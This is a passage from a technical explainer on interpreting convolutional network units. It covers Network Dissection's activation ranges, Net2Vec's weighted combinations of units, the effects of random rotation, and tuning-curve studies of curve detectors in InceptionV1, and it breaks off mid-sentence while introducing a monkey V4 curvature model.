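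For the idealised units, using five activation ranges recovers much of the information that a single threshold loses. If the scale has ten names, each of the ramp's five ranges matches two neighbouring names perfectly, in order from lowest to highest. For a tuned unit with straight flanks and a peak at 0.5, the highest range matches the two middle names and the lowest matches the first and last. For a steep switch, the lowest and highest ranges together cover most of the scale.

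K-Means is essential for telling the ramp from the switch because it groups activations by their actual values. Ranges based on percentiles would again depend only on the ranking, so the two units would tie in every range.

La Rosa and colleagues used existing labels, mainly from the ADE20K collection of scene photographs, so they had no such names. The table gives the mean IoU for the last layer of five networks. The first two columns of scores use only the strongest 0.5% of activations, and range 5 contains the highest activations.

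| Network and training data | Single label | Formula | Range 1 | Range 2 | Range 3 | Range 4 | Range 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Places | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| DenseNet-161, Places | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
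| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

In the lowest range, many units had the same few formulas, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues also got formulas of this kind in every range of an untrained network, so weak activations should not be taken as the most meaningful. La Rosa and colleagues call ranges with such formulas unspecialized activations. In the first network in the table, range 1 was unspecialized in 93% of the units they sampled, range 2 in 37%, and the higher ranges in almost none. DenseNet-161's layer keeps negative values, so the activations near zero are in the middle, and range 3 was unspecialized in 95% of the units.

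Large regions can score high even when they are unrelated. Two unrelated regions covering a third and a half of all pixels would have an expected IoU of 0.25, close to several of the scores for range 1.

La Rosa and colleagues use the term progressive specialization for a pattern they describe above the unspecialized ranges. In layers that replace negative values with zero, lower activations tend to match general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones match more specific objects. Unit 455 of the ResNet-18, for example, matches streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. In the image, the lower activations often surround the object that the higher ones cover.

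This is the closest these results come to a graded response, but it isn't evidence that units track a measured attribute. "Street" and "street in a particular setting" differ in kind as well as degree. Interpolation probably also produces some of the surrounding region, because it puts a band of intermediate values around every peak.

Many units had no common theme. Unit 368 matched windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels. In a sample of 128 units, only about 15% matched related concepts in every range, although La Rosa and colleagues caution that this judgement is subjective. Using more ranges didn't help much, because most of the additional labels were repeats and the scores fell slightly.

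Intermediate activations seem to affect the network's predictions. Masking range 1 changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking any one of the other four ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%. These figures are a good reason not to treat everything below the threshold as noise, but they don't show that a weak activation matters as much as a strong one, because the ranges cover different numbers of positions.

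La Rosa and colleagues also widened a single range from the strongest 0.5% of activations to the strongest 50%. Colour labels became more common and object labels less common, in line with what Zhou and colleagues found with looser thresholds. The area limit predicts a gain for colours, because a larger m raises the maximum score for common concepts.

La Rosa and colleagues argue that size can't be the whole explanation, because colours and objects have similar average areas but change in opposite directions. This isn't decisive if those averages are taken only over the images that contain each concept, because a colour appears in far more images than an object does (about 120 times as many in Broden) and so covers much more of the dataset. Their stronger argument is that equally large shares taken from the weakest activations produced a different mix of labels, which the area limit can't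 explain.

### Masks for concepts that a user types in

All of these methods depend on someone having labelled the right concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) removed that restriction in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* by using an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which marks the image regions that match phrases a user types in. In a test on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species, the phrases included "long-legged bird" and "curved bird's bill".

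In the highest of the five activation ranges, the bird network's mean IoU was 0.077 with the model's masks and 0.052 with human labels from ADE20K. The human labels also produced some strange matches, such as "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328. For a network trained on Places, for which ADE20K is a natural choice, the highest range scored 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with the human labels.

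The method can now test for curvature, but only as present or absent. It turns both the segmentation and the activations into binary masks, and the label "curved bird's bill" applies equally to a slightly bent bill and a hooked one.

Adding "slightly curved bill" and "sharply curved bill" would bring back the problem of bins, with less control over them. The user organises phrases into groups, and the segmentation model assigns each pixel one phrase from each group. The user can choose the number of phrases, but the model determines the boundaries between them, and so how much area each covers. La Rosa and Gilpin warn about a similar problem when "animal" and "cat" are in the same group. They also report that segmentation models are less effective with abstract concepts such as patterns, partly because their training uses phrases like "a photo of a ...", which suit objects better.

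The segmentation model computes a score for every phrase at every pixel before it picks one. Keeping those scores would avoid the binary masks, but they wouldn't necessarily measure the degree of the attribute. They indicate how well a phrase fits, and as Parikh and Grauman pointed out about smiling, confidence that an attribute is present is different from how strongly it is present.

### Does the choice of cut-off matter?

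The 0.5% activation threshold affects the labels Network Dissection produces. Bau and colleagues describe their qualitative results as "insensitive to the IoU threshold", but that statement concerns the 0.04 cut-off and the order of the networks, not the activation threshold.

A lower cut-off would solve some of the problems above. At 0.01, for instance, a scale with three names could have detectors, and the tuned unit on the boundary between two bins would get a label. But the ramp and the switch have identical scores, so no cut-off can separate them.

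## Testing whether one unit is enough: Net2Vec

A unit's Network Dissection score doesn't show how much of a concept the other units in the layer encode. In the earlier table of invented responses, neither unit A nor unit B tracks curvature, but the difference between their responses tracks it perfectly. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi designed *Net2Vec* to compare, for each concept, the best single unit in a layer with a weighted combination of all the units.

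Net2Vec gives a reason to expect combinations of units to matter. A layer usually has far fewer units than there are things to tell apart in a complex scene. AlexNet's last convolutional layer, for example, has 256 units, while Broden has 1,197 concepts. If the layer represents most of those concepts, some must share units.

Most of the experiments use an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with Broden as the probe dataset. The segmentation test asks which pixels belong to a concept, and the classification test asks whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. Segmentation covers 682 concepts because scenes and textures have no outlines. Classification covers 1,189, which is all of Broden except eight scenes with no validation images. (Subtracting the 468 scenes and 47 textures from 1,197 leaves exactly 682, so the double counting in Broden's category totals probably lies among objects, parts,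 materials and colours.)

### Choosing the best unit

For single units, Fong and Vedaldi follow Network Dissection closely, keeping its 0.5% activation threshold and its IoU pooled over many images, which they call the set IoU. They pick the best unit on one set of images and report its score on another. Without that split, the best of 256 units would look better than it is, since some units match a concept well on a particular set of images by luck.

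Net2Vec's segmentation test pools only images that contain the concept, whereas Network Dissection also includes images that contain other concepts from the same category. In the earlier dog example, the third photograph has no dog, so excluding it raises the score from 400/4,500 (0.089) to 400/4,000 (0.1). A unit that responded to horses as strongly as to dogs could still score well on "dog" if few photographs contained both. The test therefore measures how well a unit separates a dog from its surroundings, but gives little evidence of whether the unit is specific to dogs.

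### Learning a weight for every unit

The combination uses the same thresholded activations. Each unit k gets a weight wₖ, and the prediction at each position is

M(x; w) = σ( Σ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

The square brackets equal 1 if the activation Aₖ(x) exceeds the unit's threshold Tₖ and 0 otherwise. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. A position counts as part of the concept if that number is above 0.5, meaning the weighted sum is positive. The weights together form the concept vector.

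In this invented example, three units have weights of 2, 1.5 and −2, and six positions run across a photograph of a dog beside a rug.

| Position | Contents | Head unit (2) | Fur unit (1.5) | Rug unit (−2) | Weighted sum | After σ | Marked as dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 2 | Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 3 | Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | Yes |
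| 4 | Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | Yes |
| 5 | Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 6 | Rug | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 | No |

The head unit alone has an IoU of 1/4. The fur unit has an IoU of 2/5, lowered by its response to the rug. Combining the units raises the IoU to 3/4, because the head unit adds a position that the fur unit misses and the rug unit's negative weight cancels the fur unit's response to the rug. The rug unit's own IoU with "dog" is zero, so anyone choosing units only by their individual scores would have left it out.

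Fong and Vedaldi learn the weights by gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps to reduce a measure of error. Most concepts fill less than half of the image, so the measure counts errors on concept pixels more heavily. If dogs fill 20% of the pixels in the training images, a dog pixel counts four times as much as a background pixel. If a concept fills 0.5% of them, its pixels count 199 times as much.

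### Recognising a concept anywhere in an image

The classification test skips the threshold. It averages each activation map over all of its positions, multiplies each average by a weight and adds a constant b:

f(x) = σ( b + Σ wₖ · mean of Aₖ(x) )

The result is the estimated probability that the image contains the concept. During training, images with and without the concept are equally likely to be sampled. The validation set is balanced too, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

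To find out how many units it takes to represent a concept, Fong and Vedaldi rank the units by the absolute size of their weights, keep the top F, and learn new weights for those alone. The retraining matters because the original weights were learned for all the units together.

In the classification test, the single unit also comes from this procedure, with F set to 1. This could make the single-unit result somewhat too low, because a different unit might have done better on its own. Units A and B would both get large weights for curvature although neither is useful alone, and a unit with small activations needs a large weight to have any effect.

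### How often a combination wins

The table gives the share of concepts for which the learned weights do at least as well as the single unit on the validation images.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Ties count in favour of the combination, and a combination can always reproduce a single unit by setting every other weight to zero, so a high share is less informative than the size of the gain. In networks trained on labelled images, including VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, combinations scored two to four times as high in segmentation as the best unit.

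In AlexNets trained without labels, for example by tracking objects in video or predicting sounds, the gain was five to six times. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that these networks spread Broden's concepts over more units. Bau and colleagues found few object detectors in such networks, but some of the missing concepts may be present in combinations of units.

The number of units a concept needs depends on the test. In segmentation at conv5, average performance peaked with 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, most categories stopped improving at around 50 units, and scenes at around 15.

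For parts and materials, segmentation got worse when more than eight units were available, although the extra units can't have removed information. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to training, which becomes less stable as the number of weights grows. A better training procedure might have put the peak somewhere else, so the number of units at the peak isn't a count of the units that carry a concept.

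### Why the learned weights sometimes lose

At conv5, the best unit beat the weighted combination for about a quarter of the concepts in segmentation. The best possible weights can't do worse than the best unit on the training images, so either training didn't find good weights for these concepts or the weights didn't carry over to new images. The result therefore doesn't show that one unit is enough for them.

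The failures are consistent with this explanation. In segmentation, most of these concepts had between 10 and 100 training images or filled less than 1% of the image on average. In classification, 103 of the 133 failures at conv5 had at most 20 training images with the concept, and all but one had fewer than 100. With 256 weights and 20 positive examples, training can easily fit accidental features of the examples.

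Small objects have a further problem at conv5, where AlexNet's activation maps are only 13 × 13. Each position is about 0.6% of the image, so an object that fills less than 1% covers fewer than two positions. Because the error measure counts the object's few pixels so heavily, small changes in the activations there can have a large effect on the learned weights.

Later experiments support the idea that resolution is part of the problem. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) used nearly the same error measure to fit a separate concept vector to each image. In one layer of EfficientNet, a newer image classifier, 14.5% of the fits failed completely when the masks were compared on a 50 × 50 grid, but only 0.4% failed on a 200 × 200 grid. Some objects disappeared from the masks at the coarser resolution.

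### Units that serve many concepts

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each unit was best for. About 15% of conv1 units were best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and a similar share were best for at least 30 in classification. In most layers, many other units were not the best for any concept.

Some sharing is unavoidable because there are more concepts than conv1 units. The paper gives an average of 10.7 concepts per unit in segmentation and 18.6 in classification. The heavily shared units serve roughly twice the average. These averages imply a version of AlexNet with 64 first-layer units instead of the original 96.

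A unit shared by several concepts may still have a single meaning. Unit 66 at conv5 outlines sheep, horses and cows well, and Fong and Vedaldi interpret it as detecting farm animals' torsos. Broden has no label for that, so one fairly clear meaning shows up as three concepts. The curved-edge unit in the earlier example could likewise be the best unit for wheels, plates and arches.

Single-unit scores and learned weights agree to a considerable extent. In conv3 and later layers, a unit's IoU correlated significantly with its weight for about 80% of concepts, compared with 47% at conv1. But this calculation replaces negative weights with zero, so it leaves out units that help by cancelling false alarms, like the rug unit or unit B.

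Fong and Vedaldi suggest measuring one unit's contribution either by its share of the total absolute weight or by dividing the best unit's IoU by the combination's. In the dog example, the second measure is 0.4/0.75, or 0.53. It is easier to interpret because a value near 1 means that the combination adds little to the best unit.

### Images where the best unit marks nothing

The set IoU pools all images, so it can hide large differences between them. Suppose five photographs each contain a dog that covers 100 pixels. One unit marks 20 pixels of every dog, and another marks all of one dog and nothing in the other four photographs. Neither unit marks any pixels outside the dogs, so both have a set IoU of 100/500, or 0.2.

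*Net2Vec* therefore also reports the IoU for each image separately. For "dog" and "train", the best unit scores zero on many images, often because none of its activations exceed the threshold. The missed pixels in such images still enlarge the union and lower the set IoU, so Fong and Vedaldi aren't quite right when they write that the set IoU doesn't consider these images. But you can't tell from the set IoU that the unit has missed whole images.

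Net2Vec also shows example masks from across the range of non-zero scores. For "dog" and "airplane", the combination's masks were informative even near the bottom of its range, whereas the best unit's masks became interpretable only towards the top.

For a graded attribute such as a dog's size, plotting a unit's per-image IoU against the attribute can reveal that the unit scores zero on every small dog and well on every large one. But a zero only means that the response stayed below the threshold, so the plot can't show whether the unit responds weakly to small dogs or not at all.

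### Does colour need more units because it is graded?

Colour is the only category in Broden that comes from dividing a continuous scale into names. It also needed the most units in segmentation, and for some colours, combinations of units outperformed single units by up to four times. These results may suggest, but don't establish, that networks spread graded attributes over more units than they use for objects.

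The area limit from the previous section offers a less interesting explanation. For an average colour, which covers 9.1% of the pixels, it caps a single unit's IoU at 0.055. A combination of F units can mark up to F times as much area, which raises the cap to 0.44 with 8 units and 0.88 with 16. Covering the colour completely takes at least 19 units, and more if their active regions overlap. The additional area alone could therefore produce a fourfold gain over a single unit.

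Objects are much less affected. The average Broden object appears in only 491 of more than 60,000 images. If all of a unit's strong responses fell in those images, they could cover about 60% of each image. The average colour name appears in nearly every image, so a unit can't concentrate its responses in the same way.

The choice of layer is another problem. Performance generally improved from early layers to later ones, except for colour. Fong and Vedaldi varied the number of units for segmentation only at conv5, so the figure of 128 comes from a layer where colour is poorly represented. Colour labels also vary from pixel to pixel, which a 13 × 13 map can't reproduce, and the average for colour covers only eleven concepts.

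A graded explanation remains possible, but the experiment doesn't test it. A test would have to compare activations with measured hue or brightness, or at least check whether the concept vectors for neighbouring colours are more alike than those for distant colours. Fong and Vedaldi compared the distances between concept vectors with those in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found good agreement for colours. However, WordNet records how words are related and has no scale of hue.

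### Why random combinations do worse than single units

An experiment in the original Network Dissection paper seems to contradict *Net2Vec*. Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are more interpretable than random combinations of units. Earlier work had found no difference. If that were true, a unit's label would not describe anything particular to that unit.

They took the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places and applied a random rotation. This replaces the 256 activations at each position with 256 new values, each a different weighted sum of the originals. With only two units, u₁ and u₂, a rotation by 45° gives

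- v₁ = 0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂
- v₂ = −0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂

If u₁ responds to dogs and u₂ to cars, v₁ responds to both. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers u₁ and u₂. The rest of the network could reverse it and classify images exactly as well as before.

Network Dissection found 80% fewer unique detectors after the rotation. Partial rotations caused losses that grew with the size of the rotation. Bau and colleagues conclude that training aligns concepts with individual units to an unusual degree, and that a layer's interpretability and its ability to separate classes are different properties.

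Both results can hold because they compare single units with different kinds of combinations. Bau and colleagues used random combinations of units, while Fong and Vedaldi, in *Net2Vec*, used combinations whose weights were fitted to each concept. A unit can match a concept much better than a random combination does and still match it much worse than a fitted one.

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If a concept's direction depends equally on n units, its cosine with each of those units is 1/√n. After a random rotation of 256 units, the closest new direction typically has a cosine of about 0.18 with the concept's direction.

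| Units that share the concept equally | Cosine with each of those units | Typical cosine with the closest rotated direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

A concept shared by 16 units is still closer to each of them than to any of the rotated directions, so the rotation would probably lower its best score. But its cosine with each unit is only 0.25, so a learned combination would improve on any one of them.

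If more than about 30 units share a concept equally, a random rotation would tend to help a single unit detect it. The drop in detectors is therefore evidence about concepts that depend mainly on a few units, but it provides little evidence about an attribute spread thinly over a whole layer, as a graded attribute might be.

The 80% loss is in the number of detectors, not in overlap. Even a small drop in IoU can take a unit below the cut-off, so that it no longer counts as a detector.

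### The same comparison in newer networks

Mikriukov and colleagues repeated the comparison on six newer networks. Three are convolutional and three are transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch. Putting the patches back in their original places turns each entry into something like an activation map. The table gives the mean IoU in the last layer tested, for 3,212 outlined people, vehicles and animals from the MS COCO collection of photographs.

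| Network | Single unit | 16 units | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| EfficientNet | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| DETR (transformer) | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| ViT (transformer) | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| SWIN (transformer) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

Using all the units more than doubles the single unit's score in every network. The middle column probably understates the score 16 units can reach, because Mikriukov and colleagues describe setting the other weights to zero but don't mention retraining, which *Net2Vec* included.

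The single-unit scores are also much higher than typical Network Dissection scores, partly because Mikriukov and colleagues count any activation above zero as a response, not just the strongest 0.5%. This removes the area limit on the single unit, so area alone is less likely to explain the combination's advantage. But a cut-off of zero may be too low for many units, and choosing the best cut-off for each unit would have made the comparison fairer.

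They were mainly interested in how concept vectors differ between images. When they grouped the vectors for "car", the two object-detection networks, YOLOv5 and DETR, had separate groups for near, mid-distance and distant cars. The other four networks, which classify whole images, had only near and mid-distance groups.

A distant car looks small, so this suggests that the best combination of units for finding a car changes with its apparent size. It doesn't mean that the networks sort cars into three kinds, because Mikriukov and colleagues chose by hand where to divide the groups, and dividing a gradual change would also produce groups. Schwalbe has used Net2Vec's approach to test the effect of object size directly.

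No comparable test appears to exist for networks from 2025 or 2026. Recent papers tend to address other questions about units. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) sorts the strong responses of single units into clusters and labels each cluster, so one unit can have several labels. *NeuronEye* (2026) groups units of a model that handles both images and text into clusters that stand for concepts. Sparse autoencoders go further and replace the original units with a larger set of learned features.

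Learned combinations can also be biased by an object's background. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, pasted objects onto new backgrounds and measured how well concept vectors outlined them. Averaged over seven networks, the IoU for "train" was 32.5% lower on backgrounds of machinery than on arbitrary backgrounds, and 14.8% higher on fields. Some of a combination's advantage over a single unit could therefore come from the surroundings. Training on varied backgrounds reduced the bias.

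Concept vectors can also change from one fit to the next, particularly with few examples. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) measures this by fitting the vector several times and averaging the cosines between the results. A check like this should come before naming the units that matter most for a concept, since that ranking depends on the vector's weights.

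### What the test leaves out for graded attributes

*Net2Vec* lifts Network Dissection's restriction to one unit but keeps the yes/no labels. Suppose three tuned units respond most to curvatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and only one exceeds its threshold at a time. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their weighted sum would be a rough measurement of curvature. But if the label is just "curved", any three positive weights mark the same pixels, so nothing in training favors weights that increase with curvature.

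The threshold can remove the information even earlier. For five increasingly sharp bends, unit A had activations of 6, 15, 6, 16 and 9, and unit B had activations of 6, 13, 2, 10 and 1. If both have a threshold of 12, A is active for the second and fourth bends and B only for the second. Neither is active for the first, third or fifth, whose curvatures are 0, 0.5 and 1, so no choice of weights can separate those three. Subtracting B's original activations from A's gives 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which separates all five bends.

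The classification test keeps the original activations and could find that subtraction, but it averages them over the whole map. An activation of 8 at ten positions gives the same average as an activation of 4 at twenty, so the average doesn't separate the strength of a response from the area it covers. Only this test of the two includes textures, but Broden's texture labels don't record density. The test outputs the probability that a concept is present, which isn't the same as its degree, as with Parikh and Grauman's faint smile.

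Fong and Vedaldi name the linear combination as a limitation of their approach. It can still represent some graded attributes, since A minus B is linear. But if every unit's activation changed linearly with an attribute such as size, every weighted sum of those units would too, and none could separate "medium" from both "small" and "large".

Schwalbe et al. and Mikriukov et al. both drop the activation threshold when they fit their vectors, so the problem with units A and B doesn't arise in their versions. Both still fit the weights to masks in which every pixel either has the concept or lacks it.

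## Measuring a unit's response to curvature

An experimenter can draw a series of images that differ only in curvature, rather than rely on yes/no labels, then record the unit's activation for each image and plot the results as a tuning curve. Neuroscientists have long studied visual cells this way, and the method works just as well on a convolutional unit. The experimenter then varies things that shouldn't matter, such as colour or brightness, and checks that the curve keeps its shape.

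### Choosing and summarising the stimuli

The parameters of a drawing that are not under study also affect the result. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which studies computer models of the mouse visual cortex, uses striped patterns that vary in orientation, phase (the position of the stripes), fineness and contrast. Its orientation curves average over phase and fineness, but its contrast curves use the orientation and fineness that suit each unit best. Averaging can flatten a response that occurs only under some conditions. Fixing the other parameters at their best values preserves that response, but the curve then describes the unit only at those values.

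An ordinary average doesn't work for circular attributes such as orientation: 1° and 179° are nearly the same orientation, but their average is 90°. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) shows each unit stripes at eight angles and treats each angle as an arrow on a circle, with the activation as its length. The direction of the arrows' sum gives the preferred orientation, and a long sum means the unit is selective. A line looks the same after half a turn, so its angles have to be doubled to fill the circle, but this is unnecessary for an arc, which bulges the opposite way after half a turn.

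Two opposite peaks cancel in such a sum, which can make a selective unit look unselective. This is a risk with artificial networks. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compares network units with cells from a high-level visual area in monkeys, using objects turned to different angles. The units' tuning curves typically had several peaks, while the cells' often had a single bell-shaped one. It is therefore worth looking at the whole curve before reducing it to one number.

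For an attribute that varies along a single dimension, the shape of a unit's response curve matters more than its peak. *Beyond topography* (2025) measures units' activations for rings of 13 different radii and fits a straight line to them. If the line doesn't fit, it tries a bell curve. Testing in this order separates ramp units from tuned units but can mistake switch units for ramp units. A perfect switch halfway along 13 evenly spaced values has a correlation of 0.87 with a straight line, so a high correlation alone doesn't establish a ramp.

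### Ten curve detectors in InceptionV1

The most thorough study of this kind on an image classifier came out of the Circuits project, an effort to work out, unit by unit, how a trained network computes its results. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the project in *Zoom In* with examples from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). One example is a family of units in an early layer, mixed3b, that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. They call these units curve detectors, but the term isn't based on Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04.

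In a follow-up later that year, the Circuits researchers examined ten of these units, with particular attention to 3b:379. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

They distinguish several claims that "this unit detects curves" could involve:

- Curves themselves cause the response, rather than something that often accompanies curves.
- Many kinds of curve cause it, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
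- The unit has no important second function.
- The family as a whole covers every orientation.

None of these claims is that the activation measures how curved something is.

To support the causal claim, the researchers used feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make a unit respond as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they also optimized for variety among the images.

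### Photographs from weak to strong activation

Unit 3b:379 rarely responds strongly to photographs. Its average activation is about −200 before the step that replaces negative values with zero, and only about 11% of cases are positive. Among those, the number of cases falls roughly exponentially as the activation rises.

The researchers sampled photographs from the whole range instead of looking only at the top.

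| Activation of 3b:379 | Typical image |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, at the wrong angle or otherwise flawed |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, some curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° off |

A weak response can therefore mean that the curve is too flat or that it has the wrong orientation, and you can't tell which from the activation alone.

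To check these impressions, the researcher Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The sample had a fixed number of images from each activation band of width 100. He sorted them into four groups: "curve", for curves that had an orientation similar to the feature visualization and crossed most of the image; "imperfect curve", for curves with at least one significant defect, such as being too flat; "unrelated", for images without a curve; and "opposing curve", for curves more than 45° off. The groups separated cleanly by activation.

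But equal numbers from each band make strong responses look much more common than they are. When the researchers weighted the bands by their frequency in ImageNet, the strong responses all but vanished from the chart. As a compromise, they weighted each activation by both its frequency and its size:

expected activation = Σ a · P(a)

If a unit's activation is 0 in 89% of cases, 100 in 10% and 600 in 1%, its expected activation is 10 + 6 = 16. The strongest 1% of cases contribute 6/16, or 37.5%, of that.

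For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves contribute 55% of the expected activation. The researchers consider this consistent with a true curve detector and suggest that the other 45% comes from labelling errors or noisy images that trigger the unit by mistake. That is plausible for some of the 45%, but they didn't check all of it.

### Why there is no precision-recall curve

Researchers often assess a detector by plotting its precision against its recall at different thresholds. Precision is the share of the detector's responses that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. The Circuits researchers left this plot out. The unit is silent or barely active on so many images that most of the images labelled as curves are among them, even though curves make up only a small fraction of that group. Recall would mostly depend on these images and any mistakes in their labels.

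Intersection over union has the same problem, because it depends on precision and recall alone:

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

IoU can therefore never be higher than recall. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 image patches contain a curve, and a unit responds strongly to 500 of them and to no other patches. Its IoU is 0.5. If an annotator also mislabels 1% of the other 99,000 patches as curves, the union grows by 990 patches. The IoU then drops to 500/1,990, or about 0.25, even though the unit's responses are the same and include no false alarms.

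Adding a "curve" label to Broden would therefore not be enough to give 3b:379 a trustworthy score. Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold would also keep only about one in 22 of the unit's positive responses. If the positive responses are exactly exponentially distributed, those above the threshold make up only about 19% of the unit's total activation.

Network Dissection has no curve label. The Circuits researchers note that it weakly matches many mixed3b units to other concepts, even though the units look like curve or boundary detectors. These concepts are often objects that such an early layer is unlikely to detect. For example, unit 372 matches "cat" best but appears to respond to whiskers pointing left.

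### Drawn curves of every orientation and radius

Photographs don't come with measurements of their curves, but rotating a photograph changes the orientation of its curves by a known amount. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated a curve detector, its response gradually fell while the response of the unit for the next orientation rose. Each unit's response formed a bell-shaped peak around its own orientation. Similar units in earlier layers also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but the curve detectors in mixed3b don't.

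To vary the radius too, the researchers drew curves themselves and plotted the activations of 3b:379 as a heatmap, with orientation on one axis and radius on the other. Some of these drawings raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. This doesn't show that the drawings activated the unit more than the photographs that activate it most.

The active area of the heatmap is roughly triangular because the unit responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is sharper. A sharp arc covers more orientations than a gentle one, from a straight line, which has only one, to a circle, which contains curves of every orientation. The invented activations below have the same pattern, and the columns give the angle between the curve and the unit's preferred orientation.

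| | −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gentle curve | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Sharp curve | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Each column, read downwards, is a tuning curve for curvature. At 30° the responses are 0, 4 and 8, which looks like a steady ramp. At 60° they are 0, 0 and 4, which looks like a switch. At the preferred orientation, the response is the same for the gentle curve and the sharp one. An experimenter who tested only one orientation could reach any of these conclusions about the same unit. This is a good reason to vary two parameters together, even if only one is of interest.

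The researchers also varied the colour of the shapes and whether they were filled, and the results supported their view that such features matter little.

### Angles and rounded corners

Because 3b:379 responds to curves of so many radii, it might respond to any shape with the right orientation. Even straight edges partially activate it within a narrow range of orientations. The researchers couldn't draw every possible shape, so they tested angles made of two straight lines.

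The heatmap for angles has two stripes of activation instead of a filled triangle. Each stripe appears where one arm of the angle lines up with the curve the unit responds to. Activation is highest where the stripes meet, since an angle in that position looks most like the curve.

They then rounded the corner in steps until it became an arc. The strongest activation rose at every step, and the gap between the stripes gradually filled in. So the unit distinguishes an arc from a corner with the same orientation, and its response to roundness is graded. The experiment shows how closely a shape has to resemble an arc, but not how the response changes with the arc's radius, which determines how sharply it curves.

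### Orientation and degree of curvature

The heatmaps suggest that these units are tuned to the orientation of a curve and tolerate a wide range of radii. The 60 pixels that Olah and colleagues mention are probably a typical radius within that range. "Curve detector" is a reasonable name for such a unit, but it doesn't mean that the unit encodes the degree of curvature. Encoding curvature would take a ramp unit whose tuning curve stayed much the same when the orientation changed.

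The network may build up this tolerance. An earlier layer, conv2d2, has units that respond to several nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radii. The Circuits researchers believe that these units help later curve detectors respond to curves of many sizes. This would be useful for classifying photographs, because the same wheel can have a different radius in pixels from one photograph to the next.

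*Curve Circuits* (2021) checks the description against an artificial network whose weights the researchers set by hand to detect curves. Its units approximated the real units across a range of radii and orientations. This supports the researchers' account of how the real units respond, including their tolerance for radius.

The fineness of a pattern, another graded attribute, has a much more direct measure in the same network. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines fifteen units that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. Like the curve detectors, each responds only to a limited range of orientations. But their input weights separate the earlier units into two groups. When the researchers tested each group as a weighted combination, one responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, and both mostly ignored orientation.

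The curve detectors may still encode the degree of curvature as a group. A sharp arc contains more orientations than a gentle one, so it should activate more of the detectors, although there are gaps between their preferred orientations.

### A model of curvature from the monkey brain

Pospisil and colleagues applied an existing model of curvature tuning to AlexNet. The model comes from earlier work on V4, an intermediate visual area of the primate brain, where many cells respond to a bend of a particular sharpness on a particular side of an object. The researchers showed the network the same shapes that had been used with monkeys, which were 51 simple closed outlines in up to eight rotations, giving 362 white shapes on black.

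Such a shape has several bends, so no single number describes its curvature. The model instead takes a list of points on the outline. Each point j of shape i has a curvature c, from −1 (sharply concave) to 1 (sharply convex), and an angular position a, which is its direction from the centre of the shape. The predicted response is

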